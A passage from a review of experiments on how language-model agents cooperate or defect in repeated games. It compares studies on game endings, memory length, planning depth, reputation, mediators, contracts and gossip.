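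Extended reasoning made little difference to how often the two models cooperated. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

### Models playing each other

The sixteen cheaper models formed 120 pairs, and each pair played the standard prisoner's dilemma five times. Cooperative models cooperated less than usual when they played against a defector. Most models also cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models, so a company that tests its agents only against one another will tend to overestimate how well they cooperate with other agents.

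Because models tended to reciprocate, a model's behaviour affected how others treated it. Over the first nine rounds of the cooperation games, counterparties cooperated with GPT-5 Nano 31% of the time and with Gemini 3 Flash 62% of the time. Those averages include games against the fixed rules and against copies of the same model.

The frontier models did not play each other. If Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had played each other as they usually played, Opus would have been in the position of plain tit-for-tat against an opponent that defects late, and Gemini would have scored higher. But either model might have played differently against an opponent that could also reason about round ten.

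### Tournaments with a random ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play a game without a known end. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, and was capped at 30 rounds. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the probability of ending and an instruction to maximise total score.

Each of the main tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic rules and two language models. Every agent played every other agent. The researchers then gave strategies with above-average scores more copies in the next phase, and repeated this for five phases. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

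| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When each round has a 10% or 25% chance of being the last, another round is likely enough to make cooperating with tit-for-tat worthwhile. At 75%, another round is far too unlikely. Gemini's behaviour fits that prediction, but GPT-4o mini's does not. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Gemini had eliminated every agent it could exploit, and the remaining agents could expect about 1 point a round from one another.

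The elimination comes from a single run in which GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions. The scoring also magnified small advantages because it squared each strategy's score relative to the average. When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population did not change.

The most successful entrant in the 10% tournament was a short program that used Bayes' rule to estimate which of four types its counterparty was (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a constant cooperator or a constant defector) and responded to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven in that tournament but died out in the 75% tournament.

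In a final tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, three language models faced the Bayesian program and an agent that moved at random. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%. They differed more in how often they went back to cooperating after a counterparty had exploited them, which Claude did 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude still grew from four copies to five, while Gemini grew to six and GPT-4o mini shrank to three.

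### What the models wrote about the future

The models gave a reason before every move, nearly 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label whether each reason in a one-tenth sample referred to the remaining length of the game. In the 75% tournament, 99% of Gemini's sampled reasons did, compared with three of the ten sampled from GPT-4o mini.

In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated less often when it mentioned the horizon (63% of the time) than when it did not (82%). OpenAI's models cooperated more often when they mentioned it, 91% of the time against 84% over all the tournaments. They tended to treat the future as a reason to build trust, while Gemini sometimes treated the future's uncertainty as a reason to take points now.

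The models sometimes considered the chance that the game would end but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini wrote that this risk was a reason to prioritise short-term points, and defected. Its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, against which cooperation would have earned more on average. GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending. It noted that chance and then cooperated in order to "foster trust".

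### Why the rankings disagree

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless. Affonso's figures for newer small models suggest the reverse, with cooperation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of models. Both studies tested the older GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in both, OpenAI's model cooperated more.

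The levels of cooperation are harder to reconcile. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament but only 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games. Affonso's games had a known end, included public goods games and matched models against many defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros labelled the moves C and D, asked models for a reason before they chose and matched them mostly against reciprocators. Any of these differences could matter, but neither study varied them one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

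### Known and random endings side by side

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) isolated the effect of knowing when the game ends. It shares its main title with the 2008 paper on games in which using memory lowers a player's payoff. The researchers gave six models the instructions from an earlier experiment with people and had them pretend to be students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They told the models the number of rounds in some games and, in others, a continuation probability that gave the same average length. The table shows how often people and models cooperated.

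| Average length | People, known end | People, random end | Models, known end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 rounds | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 rounds | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

The two conditions in the top row are the same game, because a match with no chance of continuing lasts one round. People treated it as a one-round game, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt stated a zero chance of continuing as when it described a single round. Nearly all of the increase came from Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time when the game was described as one round and 100% of the time when it was described as having no chance of a second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 25% to 63%. The other four models averaged about 9% under both descriptions.

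The remaining rows show whether the models respond to the size of the continuation probability. In this experiment, mutual cooperation paid 65, mutual defection 35, exploiting a cooperator 100 and being exploited 10. With those payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation once the continuation probability reaches about 0.54, and tit-for-tat once it reaches about 0.64. People cooperated more when the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, which crosses both thresholds, but the models did not.

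OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all reasoned at length before answering. Claude cooperated between 25% and 66% of the time, depending on how the game ended, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated more than 9% of the time. Cooperating so rarely makes sense in a single round, but when the continuation probability is 0.75, two agents that play this way miss gains they could have secured with foresight. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were not necessarily making an error, because constant defection is also an equilibrium at that probability.

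*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares cooperation when players keep the same counterparty with cooperation when they switch. People cooperated more when they kept the same one, as one would expect if they cared about its future behaviour. Five open models, taken together, cooperated slightly less when they kept the same one. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated almost constantly in both conditions, so the prospect of meeting the same counterparty again could hardly have increased their cooperation.

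*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports an experiment on the point at which models begin to reason about a game's length. It used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each round, every player in a group of four received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group received 1.6 in total.

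The 32-billion-parameter version, after training to follow instructions, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. The game with no fixed end had a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round, so it lasted only five rounds on average. The model apparently responded to the type of ending rather than the expected length. The type of ending did not affect the smaller models' contributions.

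The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round, at all but one of the randomness settings Teo tried. Teo concludes that these models recall a level of cooperation associated with a type of game rather than working it out from the current round. Contributions in human groups fall by almost one token per round, while the models' contributions mostly held steady or rose.

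This is consistent with Affonso's results if, as Teo supposes, larger models can do what a 32-billion-parameter model cannot. But a contribution in the last round is weak evidence that a model failed to reason, because a player who cares about the group would also contribute. Teo's published example of the final-round prompt also describes a ten-round task, lists the history of only two rounds, and then announces the last round. If the models saw that version, they had conflicting information about which round they were in.

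Phrases about the game continuing seem to prompt cooperation in both Zheng, Zhou and Wang's older models and Teo's small ones, even when the numbers don't justify it. This is mildly encouraging for a marketplace that wants to hide its last round, because describing a relationship as open-ended may make some agents more cooperative. A designer should not expect this to work on an agent that calculates whether cooperation is worthwhile.

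### An ending the players never saw

A cooperation rate can be misinterpreted if researchers are wrong about what the players knew. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found such an error in their own earlier work, in which seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could exchange promises. The first release described a game of random length with a known upper limit. It compared the models' play with the prediction of backward induction, which made their high cooperation look like a striking departure from theory.

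Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the models saw only the number of the current round, not the total. With no known last round from which to reason backwards, conditional cooperation could be an equilibrium. Their cooperation rate of 89 to 95% is therefore not evidence that they ignored the logic of the game, or that they would keep cooperating if told which round was the last.

A second fault made the models appear to defect more towards the end of the game. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, Kimi K2 used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software recorded as a defection. The recorded cooperation rate of all seven models fell to 76%, but among the answers the models did return, cooperation was still about 90% in the last five rounds.

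Without the correction, a reader could have drawn two unsupported conclusions: that the models were irrationally loyal, and that they stopped being loyal late in the game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) avoids the first error. Its games last at most ten periods, but the prompt tells the agents that the number is unknown, and the analysis assumes they do not know it.

### Newer models

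*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested models against scripted counterparties for 20 rounds, varying the counterparty's reputation, strategy and the expression on its computer-generated face. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, played the last round much like the earlier ones. Among the newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, last-round behaviour ranged from continued cooperation to regular defection. This supports Affonso's finding that capable models now differ in how they act at the end of a relationship.

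De Melo and colleagues also included a game in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The newer models almost always cooperated in it, but the older ones did not do so reliably. Some of the defection in earlier experiments may therefore have come from misreading the payoffs rather than from self-interest.

Published comparisons do not seem to cover models released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed so much that the results of earlier models are a poor basis for guessing how these newer ones play.

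### Familiar games and written reasons

In all of these experiments the models played for points, not for a client's money or a contract that their owner needed. An owner with a lot at stake might also give an agent more aggressive instructions than a neutral list of rules. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal and the story around each game, but did not do so at scale.

The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most widely discussed games, and it surely appears in the models' training data. Replacing the word "cooperate" with a neutral letter still leaves the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory could not have guided their models much, because random endings and opponents that are themselves language models make the best strategy hard to look up. Their argument rules out a memorised solution to the whole tournament, but the models could still have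 memorised a maxim such as "cooperate in long games". That would explain why the models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* responded to mention of the game continuing but not to the probability that it would. An agent that recalls such advice in a textbook game may not apply it to a dispute over a late shipment.

The models' written reasons are not enough to show whether reasoning shaped their decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the link between what models wrote about the game's horizon and how they played as evidence that it did, but the same link would appear if a model first chose a move and then wrote a reason to fit it. When Gemini 3 Pro's vocabulary changed from "trust" to "defect" in round ten, the new words may have helped cause the defection or only described it. Asking for reasons can also change behaviour, which is why de Melo and colleagues kept the games with explanations separate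 from the rest.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its move by looking inside a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as it writes. After each sentence of the reasoning trace, the method estimates how likely the model is to defect and whether it takes its counterparty for an unconditional cooperator. If the estimate changes as the reasoning develops, the reasoning is more likely to affect the move than if the model had settled on its move from the first sentence. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a designer could use it on an agent built on an open model, but not on a counterparty whose model belongs to another company.

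## Experiments that change how far agents plan and what they remember

Researchers can test what makes an agent more cooperative by changing only how far it plans or how much it remembers. This is more direct than comparing two developers' models, which differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot show why one is more cooperative.

### A longer memory

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80. Seven open models played four social dilemmas, with two or three copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told each agent that every round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked it to maximise its total long-run payoff. Agents had to write out their reasoning before choosing.

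Liu and colleagues found that a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Theory gives no reason to expect this. With the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and grim trigger can both sustain cooperation once the continuation probability reaches 1/2, and an agent needs to see only one past round to play tit-for-tat. The table shows some of the cooperation rates.

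| Model and game | Agents see 2 rounds | Agents see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, trust game** | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| **Gemma-3-12B, trust game** | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| **Mistral-7B, trust game** | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods** | 99.8% | 100% |

The count of 18 includes some small changes, such as Mistral's three-point drop in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round when they could see at least one earlier round, so they had almost no defections to remember.

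Where defections did occur, a long memory kept them in the prompt for up to 80 rounds. In the trust game, a Gemma agent that could see two rounds switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. A Gemma agent that could see 80 rounds kept defecting, and gave its partner's repeated defections as the reason. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that will always defect, but this partner was another copy of Gemma and might have responded to an offer to cooperate. The average payoff fell from 8.59 points a round to 5.19, while steady cooperation would have yielded 10.

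### Three attempts to undo the effect

Liu and colleagues suspected that the agents whose cooperation collapsed had stopped thinking about the future. To test this, they collected reasoning traces from six models playing the public goods game and had a language model score how forward-looking, coherent and specific each trace was. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the best traces. The table shows how often Mistral cooperated with 80 rounds of history, before and after training.

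| Game | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7 |
| **Public goods** | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| **Trust game** | 34.8% | 100% | 65.2 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |

These gains are large, and three of the four games did not appear in the training data. But although Liu and colleagues deliberately ignored each trace's final decision when selecting traces, 98% of those that passed the filter ended in a decision to cooperate. This was almost inevitable, because their list of forward-looking terms includes "forgive", "win-win" and "mutual benefit" as well as "future" and "long-term". It is therefore unclear whether Mistral learned to look ahead or simply to cooperate.

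Results from the traveller's dilemma rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that the fine-tuned model had just memorised a label. In this game, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and the one with the lower claim gets a bonus at the other's expense. The cooperative choice is the highest claim, labelled A3, whereas in the training data it was labelled A0. The fine-tuned model mostly chose A3, but it could still have learned a general preference for whatever is best for the group.

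Testing agents with a partner that always defects would help separate the two explanations, since an agent that looks ahead should soon stop cooperating, while one that has merely learned to cooperate should continue. Another useful control would be a model trained on cooperative traces that never mention the future. Liu and colleagues report neither test.

The second intervention changed what the agents remembered. In the trust game, it kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 7% to 97% and Gemma's from about 10% to 84%, but Mistral's rose only from 35% to 45%. Since the prompt was as long as before, its length alone cannot have caused the collapse in cooperation. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, most of the improvement disappeared.

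Replacing real rounds with invented ones gives good evidence about the cause, but it would make a poor safeguard. An agent that sees two real rounds and 78 invented ones has lost most of its evidence about a counterparty that regularly cheats it. Showing the agent only the last few rounds would be more honest, and for many of these models it would also have preserved more cooperation.

In the third intervention, the agents gave their move without writing any reasoning first. With 80 rounds of history, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game from 7% to 100%. Liu and colleagues highlight cases like this by picking, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at the longest history, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17, lowered it in four and left it at 100% in seven. Some of the 17 increases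 were small, and in one of the four decreases Gemma went from contributing to the public good 53% of the time to never contributing.

### How many rounds ahead an agent plans

A language model has no setting for the number of rounds it considers, so researchers who want to vary this usually build simpler agents. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated agents that predict their partner's moves and score every possible sequence of their own next moves. The number of moves in each sequence is the planning depth, so an agent with a depth of one considers only the current round. Each agent also gives some weight to its partner's payoff. The games used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

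An agent that gave 30% of the weight to its partner's payoff cooperated with tit-for-tat in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead, and in 95% when it planned two rounds ahead. Its own payoff rose from about 2.4 to 2.9 points a round. Planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation when the partner was a similar agent that planned only one round ahead. The share of rounds in which both cooperated fell from 19.5% when the first agent planned one round ahead to 14.1% when it planned three. With a weight of 40%, the share fell from 52.9% to 46.1%, and with a weight of 50% or more, planning further ahead made little difference.

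Planning can change the agent's first move only if the agent expects that move to affect how the other player responds. After 60 rounds with tit-for-tat, the agent had learned that its own cooperation made tit-for-tat about 99 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. For the other fixed strategies, it never estimated this effect at more than 8 points. When cooperation has so little effect, planning further ahead mostly gives the agent more rounds in which to notice that defecting is better for it.

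In a simpler version, where the agents used a fixed model of their partner, Albarracin and colleagues tried three sets of payoffs and three levels of concern for the partner. Increasing the planning depth from one to four lowered cooperation in eight of the nine combinations. With the standard payoffs and a 30% weight on concern for the partner, cooperation fell from 78% to 56%. In the ninth combination, where cooperation was already rare, it rose from 17% to 20%.

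An agent that relies on concern for its partner instead of foresight can be exploited. One agent that gave its partner's interests a weight of 60% and planned only for the current round cooperated at least 97% of the time with every fixed strategy it met, including one that always defected. It predicted those defections almost perfectly and still cooperated, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round.

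Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied agents that care only about their own payoff and learn during play how their partner reacts. In some conditions, each intended move had a chance of coming out as its opposite. Without such errors, an agent that considered only the current round never established mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner. An agent that planned three rounds ahead achieved it in about 95% of rounds, so foresight was enough without any concern for the partner. Planning five or ten rounds ahead did not improve on this.

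When these agents played copies of themselves without errors, even the short-sighted ones cooperated more than 90% of the time. This may be because identical learners tend to make the same moves, so each comes to associate its own cooperation with its partner's. Longer planning could raise cooperation only slightly, and with errors it could greatly reduce it. At an error rate of 5%, agents that did not allow for errors and revised their beliefs every five rounds cooperated 42% of the time when they considered one round and 3% when they considered ten. Agents that allowed for errors and revised their beliefs every 50 rounds cooperated 82% of the time at every planning horizon.

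Mahadew and Shock describe two opposing effects of a longer horizon. An agent that judges several moves together can more easily recognise a stray defection as an error. But the longer the horizon, the less likely its partner is to intend to cooperate throughout. At an error rate of 10%, the agents estimate the chance of continued goodwill at about 0.91 per round, which comes to 0.61 over five rounds and 0.46 over eight.

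Once this figure falls below one half, the agent expects hostility and defects deliberately. Its partner reasons the same way and correctly infers that the defection was intended. When two agents each planned five rounds ahead, cooperation fell from 60% at a 10% error rate to 25% at a 15% error rate. Cooperation did not collapse suddenly against tit-for-tat, which retaliates but does not form beliefs about intentions.

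### Reasoning that stops at the current round

An agent can reason at length without looking ahead. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small model trained to reason before answering. Partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model let *p* be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. It calculated that cooperating was worth 3*p* points and defecting 4*p* + 1, and chose to defect because the second figure is always higher. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it leaves out all later rounds.

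Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the game. The opponents were fixed strategies that based each move on the previous round. Some were generous, and others were extortionate, meaning they were designed to gain more than their partner. Qwen cooperated more with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones, and the gap grew from 53 percentage points before the reminder to 80 after it. Most of the change came from steadier cooperation with the generous opponents.

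The reminder suggests fairly strongly that defection is the wrong answer, so some of the effect may be obedience. But Qwen still soon stopped cooperating with extortionate opponents, so it was not simply cooperating with everyone. The fine-tuning experiment lacks this kind of evidence. Qwen's response was not obviously far-sighted, since those games settled near mutual defection and gave both sides low payoffs. The same reminder did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in reasoning, distinguish the two kinds of opponent. In groups of five copies of one model playing ten-round matches, the reminder delayed the first defection among the reasoning agents and had a weaker, less consistent effect on the others.

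Short-sighted calculation may also explain two earlier results. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, describe reasoning models that free-rode in public goods games, leaving others to contribute. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, also found that reasoning models can cooperate less than models without reasoning training. Liu and colleagues summarise both studies as showing that reasoning models tended towards choices that were rational for the individual but harmful to the group.

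These findings conflict with the results on foresight only if more reasoning means more attention to the future. Liu and colleagues' data suggest that it often does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that could see no history cooperated 97% of the time when they answered immediately and 43% when they reasoned first, averaged over the seven models. Defection is sensible there, since neither agent can reward or punish what it cannot see. With one past round in view, each of the seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time even though it reasoned first.

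Foresight also gives agents less reason to cooperate in public goods games. In Liu and colleagues' version, three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute, and every contribution pays each player half a point, so a contributor loses half a point. If this persuades one of the other two to contribute in the next round, the contributor roughly breaks even. It comes out ahead only if both respond or if the effect lasts. A reasoning model could look ahead competently and still decide to keep its point, particularly in a short game. Liu and colleagues cite Li and Shirado's work among earlier experiments that typically lasted no more than ten rounds.

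The effect of reasoning also varies between models. Affonso found that two models cooperated about equally often with and without it. Switching reasoning on or off is a crude intervention because it does not control whether the agent thinks about the next round, the next fifty rounds or past mistreatment by another agent.

### Changing only one side

All of these interventions require access to the agent, and designers have that access only to their own agents. Liu and colleagues made the same change to every agent in the game in each of their three interventions, so the restored cooperation may have depended on both sides changing together.

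Some of the other experiments changed only one side. Albarracin and colleagues gave one agent a longer plan and left its partner short-sighted, and Jung and colleagues gave their reminder to one agent facing fixed strategies. A designer could make either change without anyone else's consent, and both helped when the counterparty reciprocated. But tit-for-tat and the generous strategies do not plan, and none of these tests shows how the improved agent would fare against a counterparty that was working out when to defect.

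Liu and colleagues also tested unequal memories, pairing an agent that saw two rounds with a copy of the same model that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. Two short-memory agents cooperated 45% of the time, so the partner's long memory seems to have reduced the short-memory agent's cooperation as well as its own.

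The public goods version, in which one agent saw two rounds and the other two saw 80, is closer to the problem a designer faces. Liu and colleagues report how often each agent contributed, and these rates and the rules of the game determine the average payoffs. The table compares these payoffs with those when all three agents saw 80 rounds.

| Model | Each agent, all with long memories | Own agent, with a short memory | Each of the other two, with long memories |
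|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.32 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| **Llama-4-Scout** | 1.23 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Shortening one agent's memory clearly benefited that agent in only one of the five models, Llama-4-Scout. With GPT-OSS-20B, the agent earned less than the 1 point it could have secured by never contributing. These figures are rough because each condition had only three runs, and contribution rates in the long-memory groups of GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-4-Scout varied greatly between runs. Still, the other two agents did better in four of the five models and no worse in the fifth. If a designer makes only their own agent more forgiving, most of the benefit may go to other people's agents.

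## Tests of cooperative agents and rules in mixed groups

An agent that joins an open marketplace will meet many kinds of counterparty, and the marketplace's rules have to work with all of them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rule in groups that mixed models from four developers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points.

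In single-round games with no rule, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and less often in the public goods game.

### How the four rules work

Under *repetition*, agents keep the same partners. Before each move, an agent sees what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another.

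Under *reputation*, an agent gets new partners every round and sees how they behaved in their last three rounds. A fuller version also shows the records of the partners they had in those rounds. In theory this helps, because the agent can then tell whether a past defection was unprovoked or punished a partner who deserved it.

*Mediation* needs only one round. Each agent first proposes a mediator, which is a published plan for choosing the moves of any agent that delegates to it. The agents vote on the proposals, and each then either delegates to the winning mediator or chooses its own move. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose counterparty delegates gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If the counterparty refuses, the mediator defects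 for the agent, which is the best reply, so an agent never does worse by delegating than by refusing.

*Contracts* also need only one round. The agents propose payments to one another that depend on their moves, vote on the proposals, and decide whether to accept the winning one. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay its counterparty 3 points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, so cooperation earns more whichever move the other agent makes. The arithmetic is close to that of a deposit, except that the money goes to the injured party instead of the platform.

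Mediation and contracts do not depend on future rounds, so they work as well in a known last round as in any other. But someone has to guarantee that the mediator follows its plan and that agents pay what they owe.

### What the rules achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups obtained, where 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

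| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

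In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these figures are also cooperation rates, because every cooperative move adds the same amount to the group's total. In the trust game, they measure how often the first player invested but not whether the second player shared, because sharing only moves points between the players.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules allow full cooperation in equilibrium, but reputation did much worse than contracts, at least partly because of how the models behaved. All the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so many agents had a bad record from the start. Agents that had just defected then faced defection 80 to 100% of the time. A language model classified the agents' written reasons and found uncertainty about other players'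 intentions in 58% of those given under reputation.

The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record at all. If a good record earns less trust than an empty one, there is little reason to build one. (Only first-round players have no record, so part of this difference may be a general decline after round one.)

Fuller records made outcomes worse, as did longer records in the prisoner's dilemma. The latter result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that long histories are harmful. Under reputation, cooperation was higher when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts and remains unexplained.

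Contracts succeeded partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models wrote made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In most games, 70 to 90% of votes produced at least one proposal that every participant approved, and agents accepted the winning contract even more often. Weaker participants made mediators less effective. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them, and GPT-4o sometimes identified the best option but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

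A designer whose agent drafts good contracts can change the incentives of everyone who signs them. The contract terms also determine who gets the gain. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation gain and Claude averaged 56%, because payments moved points between them. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

They then simulated users switching to the models that earned more. With no rule, the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. It rose to about 99% under repetition and to 100% under mediation and contracts, as the models that handled these rules badly became rare. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed the shares of six existing participants, so nobody could enter a new agent built to exploit the rule, as a competitor in a real market would try to.

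### Gossip instead of official records

If an open system has no authority that keeps records, agents have to rely on what others tell them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. The two never meet again, and each agent alternates between donating and receiving. When gossip is allowed, the recipient publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and all agents can read it before later rounds.

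Without gossip, a selfish donor should never give, because no information about its choice reaches the agents it meets later. With gossip, a donor that gives loses 1 point now but protects a gift of 5 points in the next round. If an agent values the next round at a fraction γ of the current one, giving is worthwhile when 5γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.2. The main experiments used γ = 0.99. The table shows how often donors gave.

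| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning** | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 0% |

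Every game stopped after 36 rounds, including the open-ended ones. The open-ended and known-end versions differed in the information about the ending in the agents' prompts, and this difference eliminated nearly all giving by six of the eight models.

The models may not have worked out backward induction for themselves, because the standard prompt appears to have told agents to use it if the game had a fixed length. Zhu and colleagues removed this hint only in open-ended games, so it is unknown how the models would play without it in games with a known end. In the open-ended games, most models still cooperated without the hint, although Kimi's cooperation rate in the donation game fell from 73% to 46% and Llama's from 94% to 58%.

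The two strongest reasoners also gave more often when future payoffs counted for more. When γ was 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek with reasoning never gave and o4-mini gave 1% of the time. At 0.5 they gave 80% and 97% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini gave every time at both values. A reasoning agent of this kind is a good partner only while its reputation matters to its payoffs.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market in which six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers could write reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model in every role, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o mini, they raised it only from 0% to 13%, and total earnings hardly changed.

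### Would talk survive a liar?

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag together earns the highest reward but hunting a hare alone is safer. In groups of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, the agents cooperated 0% of the time without communication and 96.7% of the time when each could first send one word. In groups with two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, sending a word first raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%.

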